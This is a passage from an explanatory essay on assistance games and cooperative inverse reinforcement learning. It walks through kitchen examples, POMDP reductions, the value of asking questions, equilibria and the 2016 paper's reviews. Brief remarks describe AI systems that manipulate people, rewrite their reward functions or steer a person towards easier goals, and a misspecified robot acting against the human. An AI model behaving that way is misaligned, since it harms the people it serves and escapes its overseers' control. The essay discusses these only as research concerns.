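The third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save files in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the user went elsewhere. Each request took an average of 1.23 clicks with the assistant, compared with 1.37 with the existing folder predictor and 2.6 with the Windows default. The user was simulated and accepted every suggestion that shortened her path, as the model assumes. The result is therefore good evidence for the predictions but little evidence about whether people use suggestions this way.

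Planning further ahead helped only modestly. In simulations of the door game, a deeper search raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game it made no significant difference. Users who walk straight towards their goals reveal them quickly, so the assistant gains little by planning how to learn more about those goals. None of the assistants could ask questions. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of search to be enough to handle questions, but did not test this.

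### From a game to a POMDP

Alice's preferences aren't always for a single goal that ends the episode, and some concern her own actions, such as her run. The assistance POMDP covers these cases too. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., NeurIPS 2020) compares it with reward learning, in which a robot first estimates a reward function from human feedback and then optimises it.

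To build an assistance POMDP, take the two-player reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ from the example of the run and fix Alice's policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. If the robot takes action $a^R$ in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

where $T$ gives the transitions once both have acted. The expected reward is a sum of the same kind, with $R$ in place of $T$. After this averaging, Alice has no choices left in the problem. What remains is a single agent, a visible state and a hidden $\theta$ that never changes, which is a POMDP. As *AssistanceZero* (2025), which also fixes the human's policy, points out, the assistant knows neither the next state nor the reward in advance, because one depends on her action and the other on $\theta$.

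Fixing her policy also determines what the robot can infer from her actions. Alice's reaching for the coffee is strong evidence that she wants coffee if she would have reached for the tea on any day she wanted tea, but it is no evidence if she always reaches for the coffee first because it is at the front of the shelf. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's new belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it has just seen.

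*NOPA* (2023) models a helper in the home. As in Fern and colleagues' model, the helper can see the world but not the person's goal. In *NOPA*, however, the goal can change during the task, in a way that depends partly on the helper's own actions. In principle, this brings back the hazard Soares described, in which a system steers the person towards easier goals.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to Alice wanting coffee and 0.4 to her wanting tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. Asking her subtracts 1 because it interrupts her, but she answers truthfully. Making coffee without asking has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Asking first is worth $10 - 1 = 9$, since the robot will then make the right drink whatever she says. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier drink, acting without asking has an expected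 value of $10p$, so asking is better when $p$ is below 0.9.

A robot that fixes its best estimate of a person's reward and then optimises it never asks her what she wants, because once it has settled on "Alice wants coffee", a question can only delay the coffee. Replacing the best estimate with the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, does not help if the robot then treats that average as final.

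| Robot's action | Value under the best estimate, "coffee" | Value under a fixed average reward | Value if the robot can use the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Make tea | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then make a drink | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Ramachandran and Amir's result holds for a learner that will get no more evidence. If the robot can get more evidence, it needs to plan what it would do after each possible answer.

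Fern and colleagues' heuristic errs in the opposite direction. It scores each action as if the robot were about to learn the goal anyway. It correctly gives asking a value of 9, but it would also give 9 to wiping the counter if wiping reduced the reward by 1, and 10 to waiting, which doesn't reduce it. A robot using this heuristic would therefore stand and wait, which is sensible if Alice is about to reach for the tea but useless if she is waiting for the robot.

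The value of asking also depends on the policy the designer assumes for Alice. Suppose she is half asleep and gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The robot should still do as she says, and asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$, which is more than the 6 it gets by making coffee without asking. If she is right less than 70% of the time, the robot should make coffee without asking.

### Learning while working

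The same calculation applies when Alice wants the same drink on each of ten mornings and leaves the wrong one untouched. The robot could make coffee on the first day and switch to tea if she doesn't drink it. If the probability that she wants coffee is 0.6, this plan loses 4 on average compared with knowing her taste from the start. Asking her loses only 1, so the robot should ask. If the probability is 0.95, the plan loses 0.5, so the robot should make coffee and see whether she drinks it. It then learns her taste while serving her, which a robot that has to finish learning before it starts work can't do.

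It also has to ask its questions before it knows whether the answers will matter. Suppose the milk has gone off on 5% of mornings, and whether Alice prefers black coffee or tea matters only then. With the odds and values from the single-morning example, an answer is worth 4 on those mornings, and asking subtracts 1. Asking every morning before looking at the milk is worth $0.05 \times 4 - 1 = -0.8$ on average, while asking only when the milk is off is worth $0.05 \times (4 - 1) = 0.15$. A robot that can interrupt its work to ask will therefore ask when the milk is off, whereas one that has to ask everything beforehand does better not to ask at all.

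If Alice is in the shower, the robot can't ask her yet, but it can boil water, which it will need for either drink. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses this kind of waiting in a model based on Shah and colleagues'. The assistant knows that it will learn the true reward function later. Until then, its best policy balances the reward it expects against its ability to serve many possible reward functions afterwards.

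An assistant can preserve some of these options by taking all the likely goals into account. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One averages over goals, as in Fern and colleagues' heuristic, and the other picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another goal out of reach, the averaging assistant kept both reachable and was the safer of the two. But in one problem where the inferences about the goal were wrong, the averaging assistant failed, while the other sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

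### Can reward learning ask questions too?

The robot that never asks is a weak example of reward learning, which doesn't have to rely on whatever demonstrations happen to come along. Amin and Singh's learner, which designs its own experiments, shows how much an active learner can gain. A reward learner could work out that asking Alice is worth 9 and making coffee is worth 6, ask her, and then optimise the reward it has learned. In this example it would act exactly as the optimal policy for the assistance POMDP does. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) goes further and treats the choice of questions about a person's unstated subgoals as an MDP in its own right, so the system plans its questions as it would plan its movements.

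This reply is right that reward learners can ask questions too, and comparing assistance with a learner that can't would be unfair. The remaining difference is the order of events. An active reward learner asks first and works afterwards, so it can't wait to see whether the milk is off, boil water while Alice is in the shower, or learn from the cup she leaves on the table. One can describe its task as an assistance problem with a rule that all communication comes before all work. Removing the rule can never make the best policy worse, because the robot can still choose to ask everything first.

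A designer could also let the reward learner mix questions with work and plan both according to how its beliefs will change. The learner would then be solving the assistance POMDP. This makes the robot harder to engineer, because a robot that plans its own learning needs a model of Alice inside the planner, and its designers can no longer work on the model and the planner separately.

### A cursor that learns by moving

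*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to software such as recommendation engines and adaptive menus. It starts from a general game in which the user and the assistant each have their own observations and rewards, then separates cases by which policies the designer already knows. If the designer knows both, the model is a simulation for testing an interface. If only the assistant's policy is known, the problem is to predict the user. If only the user's policy is known, the game reduces to an MDP or a POMDP whose solution is the best assistant. The designer has to solve the full game only when neither policy is known, and doing so is often computationally intractable.

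In one example, an assistant moves a cursor to help a person reach a target on a line. She pushes left or right towards the target, but pushes the wrong way with a small probability $\varepsilon$. After each push, the assistant updates its probabilities for the targets and moves the cursor to where it expects her next push to reduce its uncertainty the most. With eight equally likely targets and no mistakes, it can put the cursor in the middle of the remaining candidates each time, and three pushes identify the target. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one push to the right changes even odds between a target on the right and one on the left to nine to one in favour of the right.

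Each jump of the cursor is part of the task, and the user's response to it also gives the assistant evidence about where she is going. She can provide this evidence without knowing it. Gori and colleagues used a synthetic user, so the example shows how the model works but doesn't measure how much real people benefit.

They nevertheless argue for modelling two agents. People change their behaviour as they get used to a system, so the same assistant action no longer has the same consequences. Standard learning algorithms then lose their guarantees and may never settle on the best policy. The assistant also becomes harder to judge, because a person who has learned to anticipate its mistakes can make a poor assistant look good.

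A fixed model of a person can account for some changes in her behaviour. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who chooses repeatedly between options while still learning how good they are. Her choices change with experience, but the rule by which she learns can stay the same, and a designer can include that rule in the model. In simulations, assistants with the right model of her learning improved the results for all four imperfect learning rules tested. Assistants that assumed she was noisily optimal from the start could leave her worse off than if she had no assistant. So a single decision-maker can serve someone who is learning if the designer knows how she learns.

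### The open cupboard

Fern and colleagues say their model assumes a user who is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". They think this is good enough in many settings, and the people in their games did finish with far fewer actions. But the assumption does not hold for Alice, who was aware of the assistant when she held the cupboard door open a moment longer than she needed to.

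A designer who has noticed this habit can add it to the person's policy, $\pi^H$. The state would have to record whether the robot knows where the spare beans are, and $\pi^H$ would make her likely to hold the door open when it doesn't. The robot would then interpret the gesture correctly and could even use it, for example by standing where it can see into the cupboard.

The model still wouldn't explain why she holds the door open. In an assistance POMDP, the designer supplies her policy, and only the robot's policy is chosen to maximise her reward. Holding the door open takes her a second now and may bring her better coffee next week, but her policy isn't chosen by weighing one against the other. If the designer had never seen the gesture and had left it out, solving the POMDP would not show that she might benefit from making it.

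Whether Alice should hold the door open depends on how the robot interprets it. If the robot treats the open door as a hint, it can find the beans by itself when the tin is empty, but if it treats the door as an accident, she has wasted her time. The right interpretation depends in turn on whether she would hold the door open without a reason. Gori and colleagues say that one advantage of modelling two agents is that the assistant can recognise an action performed only to teach it. To work out when Alice should teach, the model has to let her choose her policy too.

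## The 2016 two-player game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) lets Alice choose her policy as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. In a Markov game, several players act in one changing world, and the next state depends on the current state and on what all of them do. "Identical payoffs" means that whatever one player earns at a step, the other earns too. The players here are a human, H, and a robot, and the game is the list

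$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

One of Alice's mornings can illustrate every item on the list. She wants either coffee or tea, and the robot makes the drinks. The coffee and the tea are in the same cupboard. She is on her way to wash her face, but she can stop to hold the cupboard open.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | World states, which both players see | Cold kettle, hot kettle, coffee served, tea served, finished |
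| $A^H$ | The human's actions | Wash her face, hold the cupboard open |
| $A^R$ | The robot's actions | Boil water, make coffee, make tea, wait |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of each next state | Boiling heats a cold kettle; with a hot kettle, making a drink serves it; a served drink leads to the finish; nothing else has an effect |
| $\Theta$ | Possible reward parameters | Coffee, tea |
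| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward both players earn | 10 when the drink she wants is served, minus 1 whenever she holds the cupboard open |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | Joint prior over the starting state and $\theta$ | The kettle is certainly cold; coffee has probability 0.6 and tea 0.4 |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 1, because the game is short |

The prior is a joint distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, so the two can be correlated. If Alice tended to leave the teapot out on days when she wanted tea, the robot could learn something about $\theta$ from seeing the teapot before either of them had moved.

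### One morning, step by step

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from $P_0$. Suppose $\theta$ is tea. Only Alice learns this, though both she and the robot know the odds were 0.6 to 0.4. They see a cold kettle and choose their actions at the same time, so neither can react to the other yet. Alice holds the cupboard open while the robot boils the water. Because she pauses, both receive a reward of −1.

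At the second step the kettle is hot, and each player has seen what the other did. The robot makes tea and Alice washes her face, which earns nothing. At the third step the tea is on the table and both earn 10, which brings the total reward for the morning to 9.

Alice's policy can depend on $\theta$ and on every past state and action, while the robot's can depend only on the past states and actions. The robot doesn't see the rewards it earns. If it did, it would know what Alice wanted after serving one drink.

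In this game, $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. This excludes some of the lessons that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in their introduction, where the human shows the robot the backup coffee supplies and the robot asks about a button with a puffy steam symbol. Those lessons teach facts about the kitchen, but a robot in this game already sees the whole state and knows what every action does. So when Alice opens the cupboard, the robot can learn only about what she wants, because it already knows where the beans are.

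### Why Alice stops on her way to the bathroom

The table gives the average reward per morning for three policies of Alice's and three of the robot's. The robot always boils the water first.

| | Robot always makes coffee | Robot makes tea if the cupboard opens, otherwise coffee | Robot makes coffee if the cupboard opens, otherwise tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice never opens it | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Alice opens it when she wants tea | 5.6 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
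| Alice opens it when she wants coffee | 5.4 | −0.6 | 9.4 |

No pair of policies scores higher than 9.6. To get the drink right every time, the robot must be able to tell the two kinds of morning apart, so Alice has to open the cupboard on one kind. She loses the least reward by doing so on the rarer kind. The robot can then infer from an unopened cupboard that she wants coffee.

The reward function gives nothing for teaching, and opening the cupboard by itself loses 1. Alice opens it on a tea morning because this earns 9 if the robot understands, while going straight to wash earns 0. The robot gets no bonus for estimating $\theta$ correctly. If Alice is signalling for tea, it takes her action into account because that raises the average reward from 5.6 to 9.6. In a remark after their definition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the game does not reward teaching or learning in themselves,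 and contrast it with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is the objective.

The contrast matters when the robot would have no use for the knowledge. If the tea ran out, the robot could only make coffee, so Alice would stop opening the cupboard. The robot would not learn what she would have preferred, but neither of them would be worse off. A teacher who aimed only to make the robot's beliefs accurate would still hold the cupboard open.

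With the same odds and rewards, the robot that asked Alice every morning earned an average of 9. The average is slightly higher in the game because Alice volunteers the information only when the robot would otherwise get her drink wrong.

### A helper on commission

Suppose Alice replaces the robot with a man who gets a commission of 2 on every coffee he makes and nothing for tea. He will make coffee whatever she does with the cupboard, even if he knows exactly what an open cupboard means. She can work this out, so she stops opening it, and her average goes back to 6.

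Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent with his own desires. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that the ideal remedy is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People can almost never write one, because they fail to foresee some circumstances and a court can't verify others. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

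A cruder arrangement is for the principal to sell the agent the whole project for a lump sum, which can work if the agent doesn't mind risk and has the money. The agent then keeps the returns, so he has every reason to choose well. Usually this isn't possible, and the principal has to give up part of the gain to get the agent to work productively.

CIRL needs no contract because the robot's payoff is Alice's reward. She doesn't have to pay it to help her, and she can trust it to act on whatever she reveals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the setting in which people design AI agents "ultimately cooperative" for this reason, but they add that a robot in practice pursues the reward function its designers wrote down. Where that function differs from what people value, the robot and the human each try to do well by their own measure, even at the other's expense. For example, a robot that earned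 a point for every coffee it made would treat Alice as the man on commission does.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic". They reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their reward functions, alter their hardware or manipulate people. The 2016 game excludes both kinds of system by definition, because it rewards the robot according to the true $\theta$ rather than anyone's attempt to write it down.

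### A coordinator who can't see θ

The table had only nine cells, so finding the best pair was easy. In a larger game, the designer faces a circular problem because Alice's best policy depends on the robot's, and the robot's depends on hers. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper avoids this circularity by turning the game into a problem with one decision-maker.

The method comes from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) study controllers that share some of their information and keep the rest private. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared information. The coordinator gives each controller a rule, which they call a prescription, for turning private information into an action. It gives rules instead of specific actions because the right action may depend on something the coordinator can't see.

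Their smallest example has two controllers. Each sees a common signal and a private one, and chooses between two actions. Each signal has two possible values. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals a controller might see, so each controller has 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. The coordinator can instead take the two values of the common signal separately. For either value, a controller has only four possible rules for choosing an action from its private signal. That makes 16 pairs of rules for each value, so the coordinator has to evaluate 32 pairs in all.

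In Alice's kitchen, the coordinator sees the kettle and everyone's past actions, but not which drink she wants. At each step it does two things:

- It gives Alice a rule $\delta^H: \Theta \to A^H$, which assigns one of her actions to each value of $\theta$. There are four such rules: always wash, always open the cupboard, open it only for tea, and open it only for coffee.
- It gives the robot an action, such as boiling water. The robot has no private information, so it doesn't need a rule.

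Alice applies the rule to her own $\theta$ and acts. The coordinator sees her action and updates its probabilities. If its probability for $\theta$ was $b(\theta)$, the new one is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\delta^H(\theta) = a^H]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the rule would have produced the action for that $\theta$ and 0 if it wouldn't. Under "open it only for tea", an open cupboard raises the probability of tea from 0.4 to 1. Under "always open it", the probability stays at 0.4. The next state adds no further evidence, because the transitions don't depend on $\theta$.

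The coordinator is now a single agent with a partly hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. Each state combines a world state with a value of $\theta$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states, or 5 × 2 = 10 in the kitchen.

The theorem also requires that the coordinator can do whatever Alice and the robot could do without it. After any history of play, Alice's policy specifies what she would do for each $\theta$, and the coordinator can issue this as a rule. The robot's policy specifies an action, which the coordinator can also issue. So the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies and earn the same reward.

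The translation also works in the other direction, so nobody has to build a coordinator. Alice and the robot each see everything the coordinator would see, so each can privately calculate the instructions it would give. One of the paper's reviewers at the 2016 NIPS conference thought that this step contradicted the definition, since the coordinator's action includes a rule for the human, and called the proof "either wrong or not clear enough". The step is valid because the robot can work out which rule Alice has been given and then carry out only its own half of the instructions. It can't work out the result of her rule, because that depends on $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a fuller proof that treats the two players separately.

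### Few states and many actions

A designer who ignored CIRL's special structure would treat it as a decentralised POMDP, a general model in which several agents share a reward and each makes its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that with two or more agents this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exact methods for an ordinary POMDP over a fixed number of steps take only exponential time.

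Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Two players each see one square of an enormous grid and must choose a tile for it. If the two tiles couldn't belong to the same consistent pattern, both players lose a point. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agree on a pattern for the whole grid in advance.

In a general problem, the coordinator has to treat each player's whole private history as hidden. If two players each made one private yes-or-no observation at every step, there would be about a million ($2^{20}$) possible combinations after ten steps. In CIRL, Alice makes only one private observation, at the start, and the robot makes none, so the kitchen has ten hidden states no matter how many steps the game lasts.

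The price is a larger set of actions. The coordinator chooses a rule and a robot action together, so it has

$$|A^R| \cdot |A^H|^{|\Theta|}$$

options at each step. In the kitchen that is 4 × 2², or 16. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking game in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. One of the coordinator's options is for the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the robot prepares bread. There are 64 options like this. With ten recipes instead of two, there would be 4,194,304.

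Malik and colleagues point out that the reduction on its own solves only very small games, because exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions. Their paper gives a faster method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may be very hard. In one of their examples, $\theta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many rules. With the theorem, the problem no longer grows with the length of the private histories, but it still grows with the number of things a person might want.

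### A belief in place of a history

Nothing in the definition stops the players from using policies of great complexity. The robot could make its choice today depend on which foot Alice put first through the door an hour ago. Corollary 1 shows that they lose nothing by ignoring such details. There is always an optimal pair of the form

$$\pi^H: S \times \Delta_\Theta \times \Theta \to A^H, \qquad \pi^R: S \times \Delta_\Theta \to A^R$$

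where $\Delta_\Theta$ is the set of probability distributions over $\Theta$. The robot needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. Alice needs the same two things and $\theta$ itself.

This follows from the standard result that a POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief. The coordinator's belief consists of the current state, which it sees, and a distribution over $\theta$. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so it has the same belief. With two drinks, the robot can therefore replace the history of play with one number, the probability that Alice wants coffee.

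Alice's policy includes the robot's belief because her best action depends on that belief as well as on what she wants. Suppose she wants coffee. If the robot gives coffee a probability of 0.6, as it did above, she should wash her face. If it gives coffee a probability of 0.3, the same argument about the rarer signal applies in reverse. The robot will take an untouched cupboard to mean tea, so she should open it.

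The human can track the robot's belief because she sees all its evidence and knows how it updates. But the update uses her decision rule $\delta^H$, so the robot's belief is correct only if it knows which rule she is following. To predict that belief, she must also know which rule the robot assumes she is following.

### Agreeing on what the cupboard means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy pair is not the same as "solving" a CIRL game. The optimal pair is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. Alice and the robot may never have coordinated, and a designer can't make Alice follow her policy.

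The mildest failure is that the two settle into a worse habit than necessary. In the table, suppose Alice never opens the cupboard and the robot always makes coffee. If only she changes, the average falls from 6 to 5.6 or 5.4. If only the robot changes, the average does not rise. Each policy is a best response to the other, even though the best pair would average 3.6 more. Nayyar and colleagues describe a common method in which a designer improves one player's policy at a time until neither can be improved alone, and they warn that the result may not be the best pair. The 2016 paper suggests this alternating search as an approximate method for CIRL, and the search could easily stop at 6.

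In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of mutual best responses a pedagogic equilibrium and proves that some are suboptimal. In his example, a human demonstrates a route across a grid without lava, and the robot later chooses between a grid with lava and one without. Her $\theta$ determines whether she likes or dislikes lava, and she has several equally good routes. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about her preference, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. But the two could use one route to signal that she likes lava and another to signal that she dislikes it. She would lose no reward, and the robot would always choose the correct grid.

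The code would work equally well with the two routes exchanged, which leads to a worse kind of failure. Suppose coffee and tea are equally likely in the kitchen. Opening the cupboard to signal tea then earns 9.5 on average, as does opening it to signal coffee. Both codes are optimal, so maximising the reward gives no reason to prefer either. If Alice adopts one and the robot the other, the average is −0.5. If Alice never signalled and the robot ignored her, the average would be 5. The 2016 paper mentions in a footnote that several optimal pairs create a coordination problem, and defers it to future work.

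For this problem it cites *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, in which Boutilier points out that it is hard to say how good a situation is while coordination is unresolved. In the kitchen, once the kettle is hot and the cupboard is open, the rest of the morning is worth 10 if the players share a code and 0 if they hold opposite ones. A player therefore can't decide whether to reach that state without a view on how the two will coordinate. Boutilier proposes including the state of the coordination mechanism in the state of the world, so that the agents can reason about it explicitly.

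Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that their reduction assumes someone can program both players to follow a set policy, which may not be feasible when one of them is a person. They suggest that the optimal pair of policies could still help to train people to be better teachers. They leave open the problem of how two independent parties arrive at an equilibrium, which they call "equilibrium acquisition".

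### What the reviewers made of it

NIPS published the four reviews of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues alongside it. All four reviewers said they understood the paper "reasonably well", the second level on the conference's confidence scale. The reviewers were more interested in the model than in the mathematics. One liked the unifying framework but found the theoretical results "quite straightforward". Another did not find them "particularly deep" and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the new model was. A third complained that the experiments used no real data and were not enough to show that the model was useful in practice.

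The judgement about depth seems fair for Theorem 1 and its corollary. Nayyar and colleagues had already done the hard part, and the remaining step was to notice that a game with a single, unchanging piece of private information is an unusually easy case for their method.

Both players need to know the probability distribution $P_0$ over $\theta$, because Alice's policy takes the robot's belief as an input and she has to know the belief it starts from. One reviewer found this strange, since the human has her $\theta$ and $P_0$ could be just the robot's prior belief. That reading is enough for the robot to update its probabilities, but it doesn't ensure that Alice knows the robot's prior. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 for coffee, which is also how often she wants it, but she thinks it starts with 0.4. She expects it to interpret an untouched cupboard as meaning tea, so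 she opens the cupboard when she wants coffee, and the robot makes tea. When she wants tea, she leaves the cupboard untouched, and the robot makes coffee. The average reward is −0.6, even though each player follows the optimal policy for the prior they assume.

The least favourable reviewer could not tell what kind of cooperation the paper meant if the human and the robot were jointly solving a single decision problem. In the paper's definition, cooperation means only that the players receive identical payoffs. It doesn't alter the reward function or require the players to have agreed on anything. Theorem 1, however, is about what they could achieve with an agreement already in place. A second reviewer raised a related point by asking for more discussion of multiple equilibria, which may have different values to the players. In CIRL, Alice and the robot can't disagree about which equilibrium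 is best, since they receive the same payoff in each, but they can still fail to reach it.

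## Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

Alice has made coffee hundreds of times and does it efficiently. She takes the beans from the front of the shelf, fills the machine, presses a button and carries the cup away. A robot watching her can infer that she likes coffee, but it learns nothing about what she would drink if the beans ran out, because she has no reason to show that when everything goes well.

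Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a second flaw in aligning a machine through IRL alone, which they consider harder to fix than a robot that wants coffee for itself. IRL assumes that the demonstrator carries out her task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently in front of a passive observer is an inefficient way to teach. To teach the robot better, Alice might do things she wouldn't do if she were alone, such as explaining the steps, showing what to do when someone has left the pot on the heating plate too long, and letting the robot try, even if its first cups are undrinkable.

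Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a narrower result, because their formal game leaves out lessons about the machine and the pot. They show that even when the only thing to teach is what a person wants, she can sometimes do better by pursuing it slightly less well than she could during the demonstration.

### A lesson followed by a job

The proof uses a special case of CIRL called the apprenticeship game. In its learning phase, Alice and the robot take turns acting, and the robot can learn about $\theta$ from her actions. In its deployment phase, the robot acts alone. Abbeel and Ng's learner drivers roughly fit this description, but in the apprenticeship game the reward counts in both phases, so Alice has to weigh any reward she loses while teaching against the reward the robot will later earn for her.

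The deployment phase is easier to analyse. According to Theorem 2, the robot should maximise reward for the mean of $\theta$ under its belief. The robot will see no more of Alice's actions and $\theta$ never changes, so its belief doesn't change after the lesson. Ramachandran and Amir's result that planning for the average reward is best therefore applies. Suppose $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first, and Alice's actions show the robot only that $\theta$ is below 1/3. The mean is then 1/6, so the robot should behave as if $\theta$ were 1/6.

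A robot that acts on the literal mean of $\theta$ can choose badly. Suppose $\theta$ is the temperature at which Alice likes her tea, equally likely to be 60 or 90 degrees, and she won't drink tea that is more than five degrees off. The mean is 75 degrees, which she will never drink. A robot that averages the rewards instead will serve the tea at 60 or 90 degrees and be right half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer to the mean reward function when they discuss the theorem, which is correct in general. The two versions agree whenever the reward is linear in $\theta$, as it is in both of their examples.

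Theorem 3 concerns the learning phase. It begins with a human who demonstrates as an expert, taking whichever action earns the most on her own turn. Call her policy $\pi^E$. The robot's best response is to run IRL during the lesson and then act on the mean, so IRL is exactly the right method for a robot with such a teacher. But now let her respond to that robot. If expert demonstration were her best response, neither player would have a reason to change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some apprenticeship games it is not:

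$$\mathbf{br}(\mathbf{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

where $\mathbf{br}$ stands for "best response to". The proof consists of one example.

### Paperclips and staples

Alice needs office supplies. Her $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the value to her of a paperclip, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. So $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples together earn

$$\theta p + (1-\theta) q$$

She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, which ends the game. The robot starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely.

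As an expert, Alice compares the rewards $2(1-\theta)$, 1 and $2\theta$. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three choices earn 1, and the paper has her make one of each.

If a robot expects this and sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of one item would be worth only 45.

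Now let $\theta$ be 0.49, so that Alice very slightly prefers staples. Her three options turn out as follows.

| Alice makes | Reward from her items | Robot then makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert choice is to make two staples. Making one of each gives her 0.02 less reward immediately, but the robot's output is then worth 4.10 more to her. If she made two staples, she would correctly show that she prefers staples, but the robot would infer a much stronger preference than she has.

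To find every $\theta$ for which she should do this, compare the totals. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, one of each leads to 51 of each, and two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips. One of each is at least as good as either alternative when

$$92(1-\theta) \le 51 \quad\text{and}\quad 92\,\theta \le 51$$

The first condition gives $\theta \ge 41/92$, about 0.446, and the second gives $\theta \le 51/92$, about 0.554. A teacher therefore makes one of each over about 11% of the possible values of $\theta$, while an expert does so only at a single value.

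The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in response. If Alice makes two staples, $\theta$ is now below 0.446, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still the robot's best response. If she makes one of each, $\theta$ is now somewhere in the middle, with a mean that is still 0.5. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. A robot that still assumed expert demonstration would be wrong about why Alice made one of each, but it would make the same supplies.

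Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how much Alice gains on average, but the totals above are enough to work it out. Over a uniform prior, an expert and her robot average 69. Teaching adds

$$2\int_{1/2}^{51/92} (51 - 92\,\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{25}{92} \approx 0.27$$

which is about 0.4%. Teaching could hardly have added more, because even a robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would bring the average only to about 69.28. An expert demonstration is nearly good enough here, and the example shows that a person can have a reason to teach without showing that the reason is usually a strong one.

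One of the paper's NIPS reviewers thought the proof of Theorem 3 was not mathematically sound, but didn't explain why. The theorem is an existence claim, so one counterexample is enough to prove it, and the arithmetic is right. The proof does have one gap, since Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what the robot should believe if it sees a strict expert make one of each. Under a uniform prior, $\theta$ has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, so she practically never does this. Assuming a noisy expert fixes the problem. Such an expert is most likely to make one of each when $\theta$ is near 0.5, and the likelihood falls equally on either side, so the robot's mean is 0.5 and it makes 50 of each. With $\alpha = 1$ in the formula for noisy choice, the mean after two staples is about 0.35, which is still low enough for the robot to make 90 staples, so Alice's best response is the same as before.

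### Does the robot have to differ from its teacher?

Another reviewer noticed that Alice and the robot have different abilities in this example, and asked whether the result would still hold if their abilities were the same.

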